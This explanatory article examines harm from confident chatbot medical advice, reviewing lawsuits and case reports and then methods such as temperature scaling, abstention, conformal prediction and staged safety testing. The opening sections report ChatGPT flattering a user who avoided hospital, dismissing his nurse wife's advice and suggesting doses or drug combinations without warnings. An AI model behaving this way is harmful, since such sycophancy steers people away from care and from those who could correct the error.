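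Sycophancy is easier to see in this case than in most. When Winters wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave" and said that most people did not understand it. It also included his religious faith in its medical advice. After the embolism, his wife, a registered nurse, wanted him to enter the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. ChatGPT told him that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation". Its replies gave him reasons to discount several people who were ready to correct the error.

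His lawyers also argue that ChatGPT gave fewer warnings as the conversation went on. In October 2024, it told him to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh. By the following spring, it was suggesting doses of supplements without that advice, and a chart in the complaint shows disclaimers becoming rarer. The length of the conversation may be the reason, but OpenAI also updated the model several times in those months and his questions became more personal, and the chart can't be used to separate these possible causes.

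The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This is good evidence that the company knew about the problem but weaker evidence about Winters's illness, because the admission concerned an update that OpenAI withdrew in the spring of 2025, more than a month before his first dizzy spell. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

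### Other lawsuits and published case reports

Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose in 2025, at age 19. His parents allege that ChatGPT suggested it was safe to combine Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug, with kratom, a plant-based supplement, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role*. If it did, the claim was false and dangerous, because both substances can cause sedation and together can slow breathing. In a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the family's lawyers said ChatGPT had not given "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal".

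Nelson often began his questions with "will I be ok if", which is a request for a probability. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* describes a screenshot from April 2024, shortly before GPT-4o launched, in which ChatGPT refused to discuss recreational drugs. Nelson also once assured his mother that ChatGPT "had to be right" because it could draw on the whole internet. Someone who believes that may not need a confident tone to be persuaded, so better-calibrated wording might have helped him less than a refusal. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, it added that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care".

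David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT harmed his mental health. He says it helped him choose medications, gave him instructions on doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He went into hospital soon after he began consulting it. A psychiatric crisis can also lead someone to consult a chatbot more and a doctor less, so the order of events is weak evidence of which caused which.

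A few cases come from doctors' reports in medical journals rather than from lawsuits. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning. After consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

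That answer was correct for some uses, such as cleaning, where bromide can replace chloride. The model's confidence in the chemistry could have been perfectly calibrated. The danger came from the question's ambiguity, since it could have been about a substitute to eat or one for another use.

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a case closer to the typical confident error. A man who developed double vision after a heart procedure relied on ChatGPT's assessment of his symptoms and put off seeking care. He had suffered a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a full stroke. He survived. Single case reports like these show that such harm can happen, but they don't measure how often it does.

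### Why nobody can calculate a death rate

A death rate can't be calculated because no one has a count of the deaths or of the people at risk. Makers of consumer chatbots have no general duty to report deaths that may have followed their products' medical advice. A case usually becomes public because relatives find the messages and take them to a lawyer or a reporter. If a man dies of a heart attack after reading in a chat that his chest pain was probably indigestion, his death certificate will record only the heart attack, and his family may never open the chat. The known cases could be a large or tiny share of the total.

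The number of people at risk is also unknown, because OpenAI counts more than 300 million health users a week but does not separate out those in danger. Dividing a handful of lawsuits by 300 million would give a tiny number that does not measure the risk.

A death soon after a chat is weak evidence that the chat caused it, because so many people use chatbots. Suppose each of these 300 million people has a 0.3% chance of dying in a year, which is an invented but modest figure. About 17,000 of them would die in an average week, even if chatbot advice caused none of the deaths. Some would have used their last chat to ask about the symptoms of the illness that killed them, and some of the answers would have contained mistakes that made no difference.

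Deciding whether the advice did make a difference takes two steps, and Wan's case shows how uncertain each one is. The first is whether stopping the drug caused her death. If an exposure multiplies the risk of death by R, the share of deaths among exposed people that would not otherwise have happened in that period is

$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

In the insurance study by Faught and colleagues, the risk of death was 3.32 times as high in quarters when people with epilepsy had too few pills as in quarters when they had enough. If the missing pills caused the whole difference, they accounted for 70% of the risk of death in those quarters. The share for Wan could be lower, because people who miss their medicine differ in other ways, or higher, because he allegedly planned to stop completely.

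The second step is to estimate whether she would have stopped taking lamotrigine without ChatGPT. She was worried about her speech and her job, and she had already tried to get a lower dose of another drug. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she would have stayed on lamotrigine without the chatbot's help. Multiplying that by 70% gives a 56% chance that she would have lived without the advice. If the chance that she would have stayed on it was only 60%, the result is 42%. Both the 80% and the 60% are guesses, and no record can show which is closer. Her appointment on 29 January is the best clue, since a doctor who knew about the plan would probably have tried to stop it.

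A court does not have to calculate such a probability. Winters's lawyers, for example, argue that the chatbot's design was "a substantial factor" in his injury, which allows for other causes. A jury could therefore hold OpenAI responsible for a death without producing a figure that researchers could use to calculate a rate, and a settlement would provide even less information.

### Evidence that models prevent errors

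Lawsuits also cannot show how many people a chatbot has helped. In an invented example, 100,000 people have an emergency, and 30,000 of them would stay at home if they had no chatbot. The chatbot persuades 6,000 of those to go to hospital, but it persuades 2,000 of the other 70,000 to stay at home. If staying at home raises the risk of death by four percentage points, the chatbot prevents 240 deaths and causes 80. People would hear more about the deaths it caused, because the 80 families might find a chat log and sue, while few of the 240 survivors would know that a chatbot had saved them. Even though the chatbot saves more people than it harms in this example, a better-calibrated model might have prevented the 80 deaths.

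The largest body of evidence from real clinics comes from Kenya. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool that checked their decisions as they filled in the patient's record and warned them of possible errors. In a sample of visits reviewed by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

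OpenAI was a partner in the study and several of its employees were authors, so it is not independent evidence. The reviewers judged errors from the records, and the study did not find a clear difference in how patients fared. Fewer errors should mean fewer deaths, but most primary care visits involve no danger to life, so detecting a difference in deaths would take a far larger study.

The Kenyan clinics used GPT-4o, the same model that Wan and Winters used. In the clinics, it commented on decisions that trained clinicians had already made, and they could examine the patient and ignore its warnings. It was not drawing on months of conversation or adapting its answers to a frightened user. The difference in results may therefore owe more to how people used the model than to its medical knowledge.

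Newer systems can outperform doctors by a wide margin on difficult diagnoses. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* described a study in the journal Science that compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Wrong diagnoses can kill patients, so the system could save many lives if even part of this advantage carried over to hospitals.

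Simulated cases leave out much of what went wrong for Wan and Winters. A simulated patient does not spend months pressing for the answer they want, hide a plan from a doctor or refuse a blood test. The simulation also starts after someone has decided to seek a diagnosis, but Winters's problem was that he stayed at home. Published hard cases nearly always involve a real and unusual disease, so they are of little use for estimating how often a system would alarm healthy people. The accuracy figures also do not measure how confident the system was in the 17% of very hard cases it got wrong. A doctor who has seen the system get five out of six cases right may find it very hard to question a wrong answer.

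## Recalibrating models and teaching them to abstain

ChatGPT kept answering Wan's and Winters's questions when it should have sent them to a doctor. Developers can try to prevent this by recalibrating a model so that its confidence matches its accuracy. They can also have it abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a human when its confidence is too low. Both approaches need a set of questions with known answers. Researchers have tested these approaches mostly on multiple-choice exam questions.

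### Temperature scaling

A model gives each possible answer a raw score and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score z by one number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers the model's confidence. A developer chooses the temperature that makes the right answers most probable overall on a set of questions with known answers.

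Suppose a model has to choose between "emergency" and "not an emergency" for three patients. Its confidence depends only on how far the chosen answer's score is ahead of the other's:

| Patient | Lead in score | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 99.8% | 81.8% |
| B | 4 | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| C | 2 | 88.1% | 62.2% |

Temperature scaling does not change the model's answers or the order of the patients by confidence. If the model is wrong about patient A, a doctor who checks the least certain answers first will still reach A last. With more than two options, two questions occasionally swap places, but the chosen answers never change. Scaling does change how many answers pass a fixed cut-off. At 90%, two of the three pass before scaling and none pass afterwards.

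*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* tested temperature scaling on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and the Arabic-focused Jais-adapted-7B, using 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Before scaling, Qwen was more than 99% confident on 69% of the English questions but answered 66% of those correctly. Using a separate temperature for each model and language, with values between 3.4 and 10.9, reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 82% to 93%. But Jais became well calibrated mainly because its confidence fell to a low level on nearly every question. In Arabic, 98% of its answers had a confidence close to the accuracy of random guessing.

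Platt scaling is a similar method that fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to accuracy. It needs only a confidence figure for each answer, so it also works for closed models that do not reveal their scores. When Byun and colleagues applied it to the confidence that mid-sized models stated about medical images, average ECE on open-ended questions fell from 0.419 to 0.042. Discrimination did not change, because a curve that always rises keeps the answers in the same order. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.710 before and after. Changing the order requires new information, such as a score for whether an answer was grounded in the image, which raised that AUROC to 0.771.

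Neither method guarantees anything about new patients, and neither can correct a difference in accuracy between groups of cases that share the same confidence. For example, the triage model described earlier was 94% confident in every answer but right about only half of the emergencies. A single temperature that lowered its confidence about heart attacks would lower it equally for sore throats.

### Answering only when confident

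In selective prediction, a model answers only the questions on which its confidence is above a cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Raising the cut-off reduces coverage, and it also reduces the error rate if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Arabic and English study measured this trade-off by keeping only each model's most confident answers:

| Coverage | Errors: Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
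|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.9% | 57.0% | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 65.8% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 44.3% | 55.1% | 63.4% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 35.4% | 44.8% | 54.3% |

At 20% coverage, Qwen would answer 200 of every 1,000 English questions and get about 20 wrong, compared with 439 wrong if it answered them all. It would also withhold about 381 correct answers. Jais gained much less, and even among the most confident fifth of its Arabic answers, more than half were wrong.

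A cut-off that worked on past questions can fail on new ones. For questions about medical images, Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose the loosest cut-off that kept errors at or below 20% on a set of marked questions. On new questions, the error rate exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 trials. Someone who tries many cut-offs and keeps the loosest one that seems to work will often pick one that met the limit by chance.

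A procedure called Learn-then-Test corrects for this. It accepts a cut-off only if a statistical test, adjusted for the number of cut-offs tried, shows that the true error rate is below the limit. The guarantee holds with 95% probability, and in the same study the error rate at certified cut-offs exceeded 20% in only one of 210 trials. But with a 5% error limit and 100 candidate cut-offs, an exact test would require at least 149 accepted answers without a mistake to certify a cut-off.

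No cut-off in the study met the limit of 5% wrong answers in any of 462 settings. At a 10% limit, no cut-off passed in the main tests for the five models together, though one model could answer about 27% of questions on X-rays and scans. At 20%, with 1,000 marked questions, the best cut-off for the five models together covered 11.3% of answers. Coverage rose to 37.6% when the researchers used half of the marked questions to train a separate program to predict the models' mistakes. The models got 31% to 72% of questions right, depending on the model and test, so more accurate models could probably answer more questions within the limit. Still, few hospitals would accept one wrong answer in five. The marked questions also have to resemble the hospital's own cases, so if its scanners or patient mix change, the hospital must mark new questions and repeat the certification.

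For emergencies, a cut-off on confidence alone may be the wrong test. A model that assigns a 97% probability to nothing dangerous being wrong would pass a 95% cut-off, even though the remaining 3% risk exceeds a decision threshold of 2%. A triage system needs a cut-off on the risk of serious illness as well as one on confidence in its answer.

### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a hospital wants this to happen at least 90% of the time and has 99 questions with known answers. For each question, it records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It then sorts these 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. (With m questions and an allowed error rate α, the position is (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)

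If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. For someone with chest pain, the model might give acid reflux 50%, a pulled muscle 30%, a heart attack 15% and a clot in the lung 5%. The set then contains the first three.

The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new patient is drawn from the same population as the 99, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the sorted order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a worse model produces larger sets.

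The Arabic and English study confirmed both points. In all 24 settings, the sets contained the right answer at a rate within 0.6 percentage points of the target. But at the 90% target, Qwen's English sets contained on average 63% of the options, or about two and a half out of four. Jais's Arabic sets contained 89%, while randomly chosen sets would need to contain 90% of the options to meet the same target. Two-thirds of Jais's Arabic sets listed every option, which gives a doctor no information.

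The 90% target is an average over all patients. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, 950 have routine complaints and 50 have emergencies. If the sets contain the right answer for 874 of the routine patients (92%), they can miss it for 24 of the 50 emergencies and still meet the target. In the study, Qwen's sets contained the right answer for only 81% of English microbiology questions and 78% of Arabic surgery questions. Sets with a single option, which a user would probably trust most, were right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic.

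A hospital can calibrate each group separately, but each group needs its own labeled cases, and dangerous illnesses are often rare. The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from the calibration patients, because their scores no longer fall evenly among the calibration scores. It also counts all misses equally, however dangerous the missed illness is. The set for the patient with chest pain leaves out a clot in the lung, which has a 5% chance, although about 2% is enough to justify a test.

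### Training for calibrated confidence

The methods so far leave the model unchanged. A developer can also train it to state better confidence figures, for example by having it write a figure with each answer and penalising it by the Brier score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.36 for stating 95%, so the training discourages overstating confidence.

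Tang and Chen cite several recent methods that train models to write calibrated confidence levels. Their own model, OmniMed-Jev, instead reads a list of possible answers and outputs a probability for each, without generating any text. They compared it with a text-generating version of the same model trained on the same images. In three of four types of task, OmniMed-Jev scored 9 to 126 times lower on a measure of miscalibration, with similar accuracy. The text-generating version did better in the fourth, counting cells.

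The new output format may not explain all of the improvement, because OmniMed-Jev also learned from more labels per image and had an extra trained component. Tang and Chen also had to reconstruct probabilities for the text-generating version. The method requires a list of possible answers, so it suits questions such as whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lung much better than open questions about what to do next.

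### Passing doubtful cases to a clinician

Deferral is selective prediction in which a human answers the questions that the model does not. Hossain and colleagues' system, MedBayes-Lite, runs a model 15 times with random parts of its network switched off and averages the probabilities. It then applies temperature scaling and computes a confidence score from how concentrated the probabilities are. If the score is below a cut-off, the system sends the case to a clinician.

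For one of the small models in the main tests, with a cut-off of 0.7, the published rates imply these results per 1,000 exam questions:

| Version | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 541 | 309 | 232 |
| Temperature scaling only | 217 | 156 | 61 |
| MedBayes-Lite | 100 | 82 | 18 |

Accuracy among the answered questions rose from 57% to 82%, but the system declined to answer nine questions in ten. It did not get better at ranking its answers, so a stricter cut-off on the original scores would probably have produced much the same result. The benefit therefore came from lowering confidence and answering fewer questions. On a second exam, another model's rate of confident errors on high-severity questions fell from 21.7% to zero, but at the 0.7 cut-off it answered only about 0.2% of the questions.

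The system's confidence also hardly changed when the researchers corrupted numbers in the questions, such as vital signs. A clinic therefore could not rely on it to abstain when someone had mistyped a potassium level or a dose.

### Review by a second model

Asking a model the same question again is a weak check because it may repeat its mistake. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each exam question from a small open model. All eight agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder, expert-level exam, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

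When the answers are unanimous, their system, ProbeGuard, measures whether the eight explanations support one another. It also searches for evidence against the answer and has the model answer again with that evidence in view. Across the tests, wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%. A change is therefore some evidence that the original answer was wrong, but most wrong answers did not change.

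With a certified cut-off, ProbeGuard answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%. Per 1,000 such questions, it would withhold about 84 wrong answers and 363 right ones. The certified limit was an error rate of 15%, but the unanimous answers already had a lower error rate, 13.4%, before any were withheld.

A different model is more likely to catch a mistake than the model that made it. Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements on their NOHARM cases: a model revising its own advice, a second model revising the first one's advice, and one model combining several independent answers. Extra review did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong final reviewer. Combinations of models from different companies did better than a single company's model reviewing itself, probably because their errors overlapped less, though different models still make many of the same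 mistakes.

### Asking a follow-up question

When an answer is doubtful because the patient has left something out, asking for the missing information is often better than guessing or refusing, but the model first has to recognise that something is missing. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed key facts from exam questions and measured uncertainty by the size of the models' conformal sets. Removing the facts had little effect on the size of the sets or on how often models declined to answer. Adding "abstain" to the listed options had a much larger effect on both, though the sets may have grown partly because there was an extra option. Larger models and instructions to reason step by step brought little improvement.

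MedConf, a method by Ren and colleagues, checks directly for missing facts. The model makes a provisional diagnosis, retrieves medical texts about it and lists the expected symptoms by importance. It marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has written. In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. The fever fits, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so confidence is 30 out of 100. Asking about diarrhoea could then point towards a stomach infection instead.

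The researchers put MedConf and three ordinary confidence measures into an automated doctor that questioned simulated patients until its confidence passed a cut-off:

| Confidence measure | Average messages per consultation | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement between answers | 18.0 | 30% |
| Asking the model | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

Token probability was too high early in the consultation, so the consultation ended before the patient had given enough information. MedConf matched the best accuracy with fewer messages, but almost two-thirds of its diagnoses were still wrong, and asking more questions cannot give a model medical knowledge it lacks.

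Questions also take time that some patients do not have, so a model should ask one before giving advice only if the reply could change that advice. If someone has a 10% risk of a heart attack and even the most reassuring reply would lower it only to 4%, the risk would still be above a 2% threshold for going to hospital, so the model should send them at once.

### What abstention costs

In the results above, abstention withheld many right answers along with the wrong ones. Withheld answers also create work for clinicians. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions a day and passes 90% of them to clinicians, the same share that MedBayes-Lite deferred on one exam. At five minutes each, these would take 750 hours of clinicians' time a day, or about 94 eight-hour shifts. An urgent case could wait for hours in that queue. Wu and colleagues argue that reviewing every case is neither scalable nor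 mentally sustainable as the volume of AI advice grows. Clinicians make mistakes too, and Tang and Chen cite research that found deferral moves errors elsewhere instead of removing them.

Many chatbot users have no clinician to take over, so a refusal may leave them with no advice at all. In the NOHARM cases, doing nothing could have caused severe harm more often than following any AI system's advice. A consumer chatbot that cannot judge a symptom should still explain where to go and how soon, and it can give firm advice about urgency without offering a diagnosis. It might direct someone who cannot afford a doctor to a free telephone line or a public clinic.

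### Why omissions escape

Most of these methods assess only the answers a model has written or the options on a list. Suppose a model gives a patient with a new heart-rhythm problem four pieces of advice, each with a 97% chance of being right, but omits the blood thinner that would prevent a stroke. All four pass a 95% cut-off. Recalibration can correct their probabilities, but it can't reveal the omission. A conformal set has the same limitation because it can contain only options that someone has listed, and in a real consultation, unlike a multiple-choice exam, that list may leave out the right answer.

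Omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. To detect one, a reviewer needs to know independently what a complete answer contains. Wu and colleagues had such a standard only because physicians had rated the possible actions in advance, which no hospital could do for every patient. A second model can draw up its own plan and compare the two, but it may leave out the same treatment. In NOHARM, instructions to be thorough helped general chatbots but made the clinical retrieval tools worse. MedConf looks for missing symptoms, so it could assign full confidence to the right diagnosis even when the plan lacks the treatment.

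## What evidence a safety assessment needs

Recalibration and abstention remove only some errors, so a developer still has to show that the finished system is safe enough to use. Benchmark scores can't show this, because they depend heavily on the choice of cases and the format of the answers. A safety assessment gathers evidence in stages, starting with tests that put no patient at risk.

This section uses a hypothetical symptom chatbot, with invented figures, as its example. The chatbot must recognise worsening asthma, the condition that ChatGPT Health handled worst in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

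### Intended use, hazards and pass criteria

The assessors begin by writing down who will use the system and for what. This chatbot is for adults with diagnosed asthma who type their symptoms into a phone app, in English or Spanish, with no clinician present. It advises emergency care now, care today, an appointment within days or treatment at home. This description determines which evidence is relevant, since a test on doctors' questions or children's symptoms would provide little evidence about these users. The assessors also have to plan for unintended uses, because parents will ask about a wheezing child and some people with heart failure will assume that their breathlessness is asthma.

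A hazard is anything about the system that could lead to harm. To find hazards, clinicians, engineers and patients can go through typical conversations step by step and ask what could go wrong. They record the results in a hazard log:

| Hazard | Worst likely harm | Safeguard to test |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot advises waiting during a severe attack | Death | Emergency advice whenever the rescue inhaler has stopped helping |
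| User does not mention the inhaler | Death | A question about it before any reassurance |
| Chatbot misreads a Spanish description of breathlessness | Death | Separate tests in Spanish |
| Chatbot sends mild cases to hospital | Needless trips and crowding | A limit on unneeded emergency advice |

The assessors then rate each hazard by severity and likelihood. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, adapted such ratings from medical device standards for AI-written notes. They class one death as "major" and several as "catastrophic". A chatbot hazard belongs in the "catastrophic" class even if each conversation endangers only one person, because the chatbot can repeat the same mistake with thousands of users. Their lowest likelihood category covers anything below 1%, which is too broad for a popular chatbot because,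 at a million conversations a day, an error rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 errors a day.

It is also better to count errors per note than per sentence, because the next doctor acts on the whole note. In 450 notes written by GPT-4, clinicians found 84 invented statements that could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. These made up 0.6% of sentences, which would count as "very low", but they could have appeared in as many as 19% of notes, which would count as "medium". The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, the company whose prompts they were testing.

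The assessors should set their criteria before they see any results, or they may be tempted to choose limits that the chatbot happens to meet. They also need a decision threshold, which is again 2% here.

| Stage | Pass criterion | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | At most 6 misses in 600 asthma emergencies in each language | No patient at risk |
| Silent run | Under 2% of people it would tell to wait need emergency care, in every main group | No patient at risk from the advice |
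| Supervised use | Fewer than 6 misses in the first 200 emergencies | A dangerous reply reaches a patient |
| Controlled trial | Emergency patients reach care at least as fast as with usual help | They clearly reach care more slowly at an interim check |
| General release | The silent-run criterion still holds | Any main group goes above 2%, or an update fails the recorded cases |

### Testing on recorded cases

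The test cases should come from the area where people will use the chatbot, such as the records of a nurse advice line and nearby emergency departments. If developers rewrite these records in patients' own words, a clinician has to check the results. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician review 60 such rewrites, eight had changed the urgency or the content and needed replacing. They recommend that safety claims report how much the results change with the wording, the answer format and the marking method. During testing, the asthma chatbot should therefore answer in the same free text that its users will see.

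Assessors need more than a single expected calibration error for the whole test. They need separate results for each level of urgency, each language and each large patient group, and for conditions that resemble asthma, such as heart failure. They also need the model's confidence in every severe error, because a cut-off that sends low-confidence answers to a nurse could catch an asthma attack missed at 55% confidence but would let through one missed at 97%. If the chatbot doesn't show users confidence figures, the developer can log a risk estimate for each conversation and ask readers how certain the advice sounds.

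To test how a chatbot handles missing information, assessors run each case twice, once in full and once without a decisive fact, such as that the patient's inhaler has stopped helping. When that fact is missing, a safe chatbot asks about the inhaler or expresses less confidence that waiting is safe. A chatbot that gives the same reassurance both times fails, even if the reassurance is right for some patients.

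Part of the test set must stay private. Wu and colleagues let two models memorise the public cases from their benchmark. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. A developer who keeps adjusting a chatbot until it passes the same 1,200 emergency cases can unintentionally produce a milder form of this problem.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

No patient dies in a test of this kind, so a "fatal error" here means advice that reviewers judge could kill someone who followed it. Suppose a chatbot makes no such error in n independent cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of that clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

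$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no potentially fatal errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about three divided by the number of cases tested, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without such an error, the true rate could still be 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free cases. At 1 in 10,000, a service with a million uses a day could still make 100 potentially fatal errors a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take about three million error-free cases.

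Safe systems can also fail such a test by bad luck. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. If it makes one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 47,000 cases in total. Checking 30,000 answers at five minutes each also takes 2,500 hours. Running 60 written cases 500 times each would produce 30,000 answers with much less work, but the answers would not be independent.

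Assessors can test fewer conversations if they use an enriched sample, which deliberately contains many dangerous cases. If one conversation in 20 concerns an asthma emergency, a random sample would need about 24,000 conversations to include 1,200 emergencies. Assessors could instead collect 1,200 emergencies directly and test the chatbot on those alone. If it missed none, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.25% of emergencies, or one in 8,000 of all conversations. The pass criterion in the table is looser, since it allows six misses in 600. That is a rate of 1%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%.

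Samples enriched with emergencies cannot show how common emergencies are. If emergencies make up one conversation in five rather than one in twenty, the limit per conversation is four times as high. Enriched samples also include only the dangers that someone thought of, so a sample of asthma attacks would not expose bad advice about steroid tablets. Hospital records leave out people who stayed at home and died, and they may be the people a chatbot's reassurance endangers most.

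Enriching a test with emergencies also distorts calibration. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 people a 10% risk of an emergency and 100 of them have one, so the model is well calibrated. If the test includes all 100 emergencies but only 100 of the other 900 people, half of the sample has an emergency and the model seems to underestimate the risk fivefold. Assessors can correct this by counting each non-emergency nine times, but only if they know how the sample was drawn.

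### Running silently beside normal care

In a silent trial, the system runs on real cases as they arrive, but nobody uses its output to treat patients. According to the abstract of *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), such trials can also help a hospital choose its risk thresholds and test whether the system fits into daily work. A nurse advice line would suit a silent trial of the asthma chatbot. The chatbot would receive what callers say and produce advice, the nurse would decide without seeing that advice, and the assessors would later find out which callers needed emergency care.

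This stage provides the first good evidence about calibration in the real mix of patients. Suppose the chatbot would have told 2,000 callers to wait, and 20 of them (1%) turned out to need emergency care. That rate is below the 2% threshold, but 12 of the 20 were among the 300 Spanish speakers, a rate of 4%, compared with 0.5% for the other 1,700 callers. The Spanish speakers would have been better off overall if the chatbot had sent them all to hospital. The chatbot therefore fails, although it passed the recorded cases in Spanish. Perhaps clinicians had written those records, and real callers describe a tight chest differently.

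The assessors need a sound way to decide who needed emergency care. *The silent trial*, which tested a tool for reading kidney ultrasounds, counted a patient as having an obstructed kidney if they had surgery. The paper acknowledges that whether a patient has surgery depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes. Hospital admission has the same weakness as a measure of who needed emergency care for asthma, so low oxygen or a need for repeated treatment would be a better standard. A silent trial on a telephone line also does not test the chatbot's own questions, because the nurse asks the questions.

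*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Researchers described and justified them in very different ways, and the review found no formal guidelines for conducting them.

### Supervised use and a controlled trial

Next, the chatbot advises real patients, but a nurse approves each reply before it is sent. To limit automation bias, the nurse should judge how urgent the patient's case is before reading the chatbot's reply. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare small live studies like this to phase 1 and 2 drug trials, which look for safety problems before a large trial measures benefit.

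The limit of six misses in the first 200 emergencies allows for chance. A chatbot that misses 1% of emergencies would miss two of the 200 on average, and would miss six or more less than 2% of the time. The limit covers only misses that the nurse catches. If a dangerous reply gets past the nurse, the service pauses at once.

Supervised use also shows whether the developer can use the chatbot's confidence to decide which replies nurses still need to check. If nurses overrule 0.1% of its high-confidence replies and 8% of the rest, the developer has some reason to check the high-confidence replies less strictly. If the figures are 2% and 3%, confidence is not a useful guide, and nurses should keep checking every reply.

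A chatbot that tells people with asthma whether to stay at home needs a randomized trial. Patients may ignore good advice or describe their symptoms badly, so only a comparison with similar people who do not use it can show its overall effect. People in the comparison group should use whatever they normally would, such as the nurse line, a search engine or a general chatbot. Randomized trials are expensive, and a tool that drafts appointment letters probably does not need one.

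Deaths are too rare to be the main outcome. If 1 in 10,000 people in the comparison group died during the trial, it would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A more practical outcome is the share of emergency patients who reach care within an hour. Detecting a change from 70% to 80% takes about 290 emergencies per group, or 5,800 people per group if one in 20 has an emergency during the trial. The researchers can also ask users how sure they are that the advice is right, which shows whether the chatbot has conveyed its uncertainty to them.

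Prospective trials are uncommon even for AI devices that regulators have authorised. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 devices authorised in the United States. Only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three devices for clinical effectiveness.

### Monitoring and retesting

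After release, the developer has to keep checking whether people who were told to wait later needed emergency care. A message two days later asking "How are you now?" is easy to send, but the replies are misleading because people who have died or are in intensive care do not answer. Suppose 1,000 people get the message and 900 answer, nine of whom needed emergency care. The rate among those who answered is 1%, but if 20 of the 100 who did not answer also needed it, the true rate is 2.9%, which is above the threshold. Links to hospital records, with users' consent, would provide much of the missing information.

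A chatbot's performance can change even if the chatbot stays the same, for example when wildfire smoke or a flu season changes who uses it. More often, performance changes because the developer has changed something. Wind and colleagues found that the conditions of use, such as the reference material supplied, accounted for more of the variation in every safety measure than the model family did. The chatbot therefore needs retesting after a change to its prompt or document collection, as it does after a change of model.

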